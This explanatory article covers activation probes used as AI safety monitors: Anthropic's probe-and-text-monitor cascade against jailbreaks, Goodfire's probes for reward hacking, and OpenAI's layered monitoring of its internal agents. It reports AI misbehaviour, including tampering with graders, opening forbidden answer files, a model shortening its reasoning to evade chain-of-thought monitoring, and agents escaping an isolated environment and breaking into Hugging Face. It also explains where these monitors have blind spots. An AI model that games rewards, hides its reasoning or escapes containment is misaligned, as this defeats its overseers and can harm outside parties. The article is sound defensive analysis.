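### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

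Each of Anthropic's training examples is a whole exchange with one label, but a dangerous answer can begin with harmless text. Like SingProbe's developers, Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) that depends mostly on the tokens the probe scores as most harmful.

For each token t, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations from all layers. The loss is then calculated in four steps:

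1. Average the scores of the latest 16 tokens to get a smoothed score, sₜ.
2. Convert it to a probability of harm, pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sₜ)).
3. Give the token a weight, wₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where the sum covers all scored tokens in the exchange.
4. Add up wₜ × (error of pₜ against the exchange's label) over those tokens.

If a harmful answer begins with 200 harmless tokens with a smoothed score of −4, followed by 20 dangerous tokens with a score of 3, the harmless tokens get less than 1% of the total weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even though the whole answer is labelled "harmful".

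The same weighting penalises false alarms. If a harmless answer has 219 tokens that score −4 and one that scores 3, that one token gets 83% of the weight. This suits a monitor that can stop an answer partway through, because one confident mistake can block the rest of the answer.

Averaging over 16 tokens keeps one odd word from triggering the probe. In tests, more attacks succeeded when the researchers removed either the averaging or the weighting, or made the window much longer than 16 tokens.

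On a live service, a 16-token window would require the server to keep the last 16 scores for each conversation. Anthropic avoids this with the running average, which needs only one stored number:

new average = old average + a × (new score − old average)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores fade. If a were 1/8, a single score of 8 after a run of zeros would raise the average to 1, and its effect would shrink with each later token. The researchers trained with the window and then switched to the running average for use. They did not test whether training on the running average would have worked better.

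The probe needed little training data compared with the text monitors. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on about a quarter of their full set of exchanges and found that more examples didn't help. For labels, they used probabilities from a larger text monitor fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, although yes-or-no labels from the original data worked about as well.

### Combining the probe with a text monitor

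When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text monitor fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then combines both scores, before converting them to probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text monitor score

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 (a 95% probability of harm) and the text monitor gives it −4 (about 2%), the final score is −0.15 (46%). A very low score from the text monitor can therefore cancel a false alarm from the probe, although the probe's score has slightly more influence.

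Keeping the probe's score is useful because the two monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to break the safeguards. They set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the Haiku monitor. Its rankings of the exchanges agreed less with the Haiku monitor's than a second text monitor's did, and combining the probe with the Haiku monitor stopped more attacks than combining the two text monitors.

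In that test, the cascade outperformed the Haiku monitor while using a hundredth of the compute. The saving was smaller on real traffic, where the cascade escalated 5.5% of exchanges. If those exchanges were of average length, it used about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the Haiku monitor on everything. The recorded attacks all concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whereas real traffic includes many harmless scientific questions that a probe may flag.

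Anthropic also claims that probes are harder to fool than text monitors, because manipulating a model's activations is harder than manipulating its output. The recorded attacks can't establish this, because they targeted other safeguards. Testers later attacked the complete system, but the probe's contribution to those results can't be separated from the text monitor's.

### One month of Claude traffic

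Cunningham and colleagues call the December trial a "shadow deployment". This normally means that monitors score real traffic without acting on the results, so the 0.05% is probably the share of requests the system would have refused. They also write that the system is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The table compares the four versions. The paper gives compute relative to its own implementation of the first version. The third column multiplies that figure by the 23.7% overhead that Anthropic reported for the original.

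| System | Relative compute | Implied share of the model's compute | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output monitors | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 0.038% |
| Two text monitors in a cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text monitor | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The last figure, 0.035 × 23.7%, or 0.83%, rounds to the "~1%" in the announcement. The match is only approximate, because Anthropic gives the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model than the Sonnet 4.5 used in the trial. The same monitors would add a larger percentage to the compute of a model that needs less of it, about 5% if the model used a fifth as much per token as Opus 4.

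Nearly all of the remaining compute goes to the text monitor. In the third version, the second monitor used about 23% of the 27.8 units, or 6.4 units, to process about 10% of traffic. At the same rate, processing 5.5% of traffic would take 3.5 units, which equals the new system's total.

Another figure in the paper gives a slightly lower estimate. If the updated text monitor would take 50 units to check everything, a third of the exchange classifier's 150, then checking 5.5% takes 2.75. A probe is very unlikely to account for the missing 0.75 units, because they would equal about 0.18% of the model's compute, more than 100 times what an all-layer probe adds to Gemma 3 27B. Rounding or longer-than-average escalated exchanges could more easily explain the gap.

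To reduce the overhead further, an operator would have to escalate fewer exchanges. Lowering the escalation rate from 5.5% to 2.75% would halve the overhead, but it would require a higher probe threshold, so more harmful exchanges would pass without a second check.

How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured from 0.073%, the rate for the company's own later implementation of the first system. The two versions just before the probe was added had lower refusal rates than the new system. These rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences may reflect changes in traffic. But the rates are no evidence that adding the probe reduced refusals, though it clearly reduced compute.

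### Attempts to break the system

Anthropic paid people to attack each version (red-teaming), with rewards of up to $35,000. The testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a subject. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions and each of those answers is at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

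| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output monitors | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two text monitors in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and text monitor | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The newest system has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is safer than the previous version. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. At the first version's rate, they would have produced 3.7, but there would still be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The red-teaming supports the more modest conclusion that Anthropic cut the compute to an eighth without making the system noticeably easier to break.

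The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system. They found the one successful attack after 30 hours, and it didn't get sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Four attacks on the first version and one on the exchange classifier did get such answers to all eight. Nobody in the paid programme managed this against the cascade of text monitors, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools, so whether testing finds such an attack depends partly on who does the testing.

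The test conditions also differed between systems. The four systems protected different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced half of the questions before testing the last two. They also gave the testers of those two systems sample questions and grading criteria, which should have made the testers' work easier.

The researchers found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through regardless of how accurate the monitors were, and they recommend testing the whole system from end to end. Such testing matters especially for probes, because serving software that caches prompts and merges requests into batches can lose a probe's score or assign it to the wrong request.

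### Why most flags are false

For every billion exchanges, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500,000 refusals. An escalation rate of 5.5% means 55 million checks by the text monitor, or 110 for each refusal. If people reviewed every refusal at a minute each, they would need about 8,300 hours, or roughly four people working full-time for a year. Reviewing all 55 million escalations in a year at the same speed would take more than 450 people.

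Most of those 500,000 refusals are probably mistakes, because few users want help with a weapon. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how few, but if the system received fewer than 500,000 harmful requests, at least the difference must be mistaken refusals.

| Harmful exchanges | Number per billion | Refusals that must be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | At least 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | At least 98% |
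| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | At least 99.8% |

Every refusal could be correct only if at least one exchange in 2,000 were harmful. The paper gives 0.05% as the refusal rate for all requests, while the announcement gives it as the rate for harmless requests, so Anthropic seems to assume that nearly all refusals are false. When harmful requests are this rare, the two rates are almost the same.

The general rule follows from counting both kinds of flag. If h is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false positive rate, then:

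share of flags that are correct = h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful exchanges with a false positive rate of 0.05%, then a billion exchanges produce 9,500 correct flags and about 500,000 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. Catching every harmful exchange would add only 500 correct flags. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.005% would remove about 450,000 false flags and raise the share of correct flags to about 16%.

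A second stage is worth its compute because the probe alone would block too many harmless exchanges. If it blocked everything it now escalates, it would refuse 55 million of every billion exchanges, of which at most 10,000 would be harmful in this example.

An operator can also wait for repeated flags before taking action against an account. If false alarms were independent, a harmless user with 100 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one refusal but only a 0.002% chance of three. In practice they aren't independent, because a chemistry student who triggers the monitor once is likely to trigger it again. Counting flags would therefore protect that student less well than someone who uses the model for shopping.

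### Goodfire's probes for cheating

False alarms are a much smaller problem when the behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by copying a solution from memory or tampering with the grader. Across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three tests for agents, the company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of recorded attempts. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying, and this broad definition may help explain the high rates.

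A probe that catches 90% of cheating and flags 5% of honest work would raise 450 correct flags and 25 false ones in 1,000 attempts if half of them involved cheating, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. If only one attempt in 1,000 involved cheating, it would raise more than 50 false flags for each correct one. Results from these tests therefore don't show how often flags would be correct on a service where cheating is rare.

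Goodfire first found the signal with simple examples of computer code. The method, called difference in means, averages the activations from examples of cheating, does the same for honest examples, and subtracts one average from the other:

direction = average activation (cheating) − average activation (honest)

The direction then serves as the weights of a single-layer linear probe. It needs no step-by-step training, because the averages determine all the weights.

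A direction like this might respond to something irrelevant, such as a stylistic habit in the cheating examples. To check, Goodfire searched ordinary internet text for the passages with the highest scores. One was about computer makers who design chips to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another was about a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but hid in the map the information it would need to recreate the photograph. Neither passage is about a language model cheating on a coding task, so the direction seems to reflect a fairly general idea of gaming a measure.

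Goodfire reports that its probes also caught cheating missed by text monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and that the probes worked on kinds of data they weren't trained on. It suggests using them to pause a training run when cheating starts, and to find tasks that reward cheating because they are broken or impossible. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and its probes need more independent testing.

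Cost is a large part of Goodfire's argument. It calls reading everything with a second language model "slow and prohibitively expensive", and mentions an Anthropic investigation that involved 481 million transcripts. If each averaged 2,000 tokens, the transcripts would contain about 960 billion tokens. By the usual formula, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 4,300 H100-hours to read them once at half the chip's peak speed. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $13,000, a very small expense for a large developer.

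The claim is more convincing for capable monitors and long transcripts. A monitor with 100 billion active parameters would cost 25 times as much, or about $325,000. If the transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens, as agent transcripts easily can, the cost would rise to about $16 million. Rereading the history after every action would multiply the cost again. A probe that ran while the model was working would avoid nearly all of this cost, but applying one to old transcripts would require replaying them through the original model.

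Goodfire's work with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, is closer to an ordinary service. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Web Directions' summary of a podcast with two Goodfire employees, describes a production system for Rakuten that detects personal information in several languages, token by token. According to the summary, the employees also discussed tasks in which SAEs did worse than probes on raw activations, which agrees with the GateWatch results.

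Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a different use of probes, which Goodfire presented in November 2026. The method makes the probe's signal part of the reward during training, rather than using it only to raise an alarm. In one experiment, models received maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, and the new method penalised the internal signal for cheating. So far, Goodfire has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. Training against a probe might also teach a model to cheat in ways the probe no longer detects, which would make the probe less useful as a monitor afterwards.

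### What developers say they monitor

Anthropic and Google have both said that probes are part of the safeguards on their public products. The digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that both now use cascades that begin with a probe, although Google's own statement doesn't specify a cascade. Both companies use probes mainly against misuse by users, whereas OpenAI's published account deals with its own models acting without authorisation.

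OpenAI began by monitoring text. In March, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the company used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its internal coding agents' tool calls and chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. The model passed suspicious cases to people. It reviewed sessions only after they had ended, so it could not stop an agent from deleting a file.

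The approach also depends on the chain of thought being informative, which became less certain with GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* summarises tests in which OpenAI told models to change how they wrote their reasoning. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with that much control could presumably also leave out what a monitor is meant to detect.

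When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less of it, and some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings consisted only of tool calls. A text monitor would have to judge such attacks by the actions alone. A probe would still have activations to read, since the model computes them for every token of a tool call, but a probe trained on other cases might not recognise the attack.

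According to Financial Express, Astra raised about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may have behaved better, but if the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because less of the misbehaviour appeared there. OpenAI said it was looking into alternatives, including activation monitoring.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor "at evading chain of thought (CoT) monitoring in some tests". He expects CoT monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

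### Probes in OpenAI's internal monitoring

By late October 2026, OpenAI had added probes to its monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. "Layer 0" consists of activation probes, set to catch as many cases as possible even if that means more false alarms. A language model then reviews what the probes flag, and an investigating agent examines anything the reviewer finds suspicious. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs before alerting a person.

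OpenAI's layered design follows the same logic as Anthropic's cascade. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a report in Spanish, the company does this because it is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

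Because of the random sample, the reviewer has to read at least 5% of all activity, even if the probes are perfect and there is no misbehaviour. If the reviewer used as much compute per token as the monitored model, this would add about 5% to the compute used. If the probes flag a share e of activity, the reviewer has to read e + 0.05 × (1 − e) of it. With an escalation rate of 5.5%, as in Anthropic's trial, that comes to 10.2%, so the sample would nearly double the reviewer's work.

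Reviewing the sample gives the company an estimate of what the probes miss. Each case the reviewer finds represents about 20 in all the unflagged activity. A dangerous session that gets past the probes has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample too. But if the same behaviour occurred in 100 such sessions, the chance that the sample included at least one would be over 99%. Sampling is therefore useful for discovering that a probe has a blind spot, but unlikely to stop any one incident.

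Some of the activity that worries OpenAI most bypasses the probes. NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which the most advanced models train by trial and error, go straight to the reviewer, as does internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The article attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes" but doesn't make clear whether the problem is missed cases or false alarms. In both settings, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

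Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. OpenAI also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. With adjustments, it applies the monitoring to some external use of its models. This coverage is reported for the four layers together, so it doesn't show how much of the traffic passes through a probe.

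OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026, when agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company hadn't turned on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations, so even an accurate monitor that added almost no compute would have made no difference.

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the monitors on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also expanded the system with this incident in mind, so the replay is an easier test than a new kind of attack would be.

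In September, a model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. If the run already followed the rule that frontier training skips the probes, the text reviewer detected it. In that case, the incident shows that OpenAI's monitoring can work quickly but provides no evidence about activation probes.

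The flags can also be used to measure how well a model behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and audits in which people try to provoke misbehaviour. If OpenAI changed a probe's threshold between two models, the number of flags could change even if both models behaved the same way. Comparing models this way would require running the same monitor on each at the same false positive rate, and checking the monitor again after every update.
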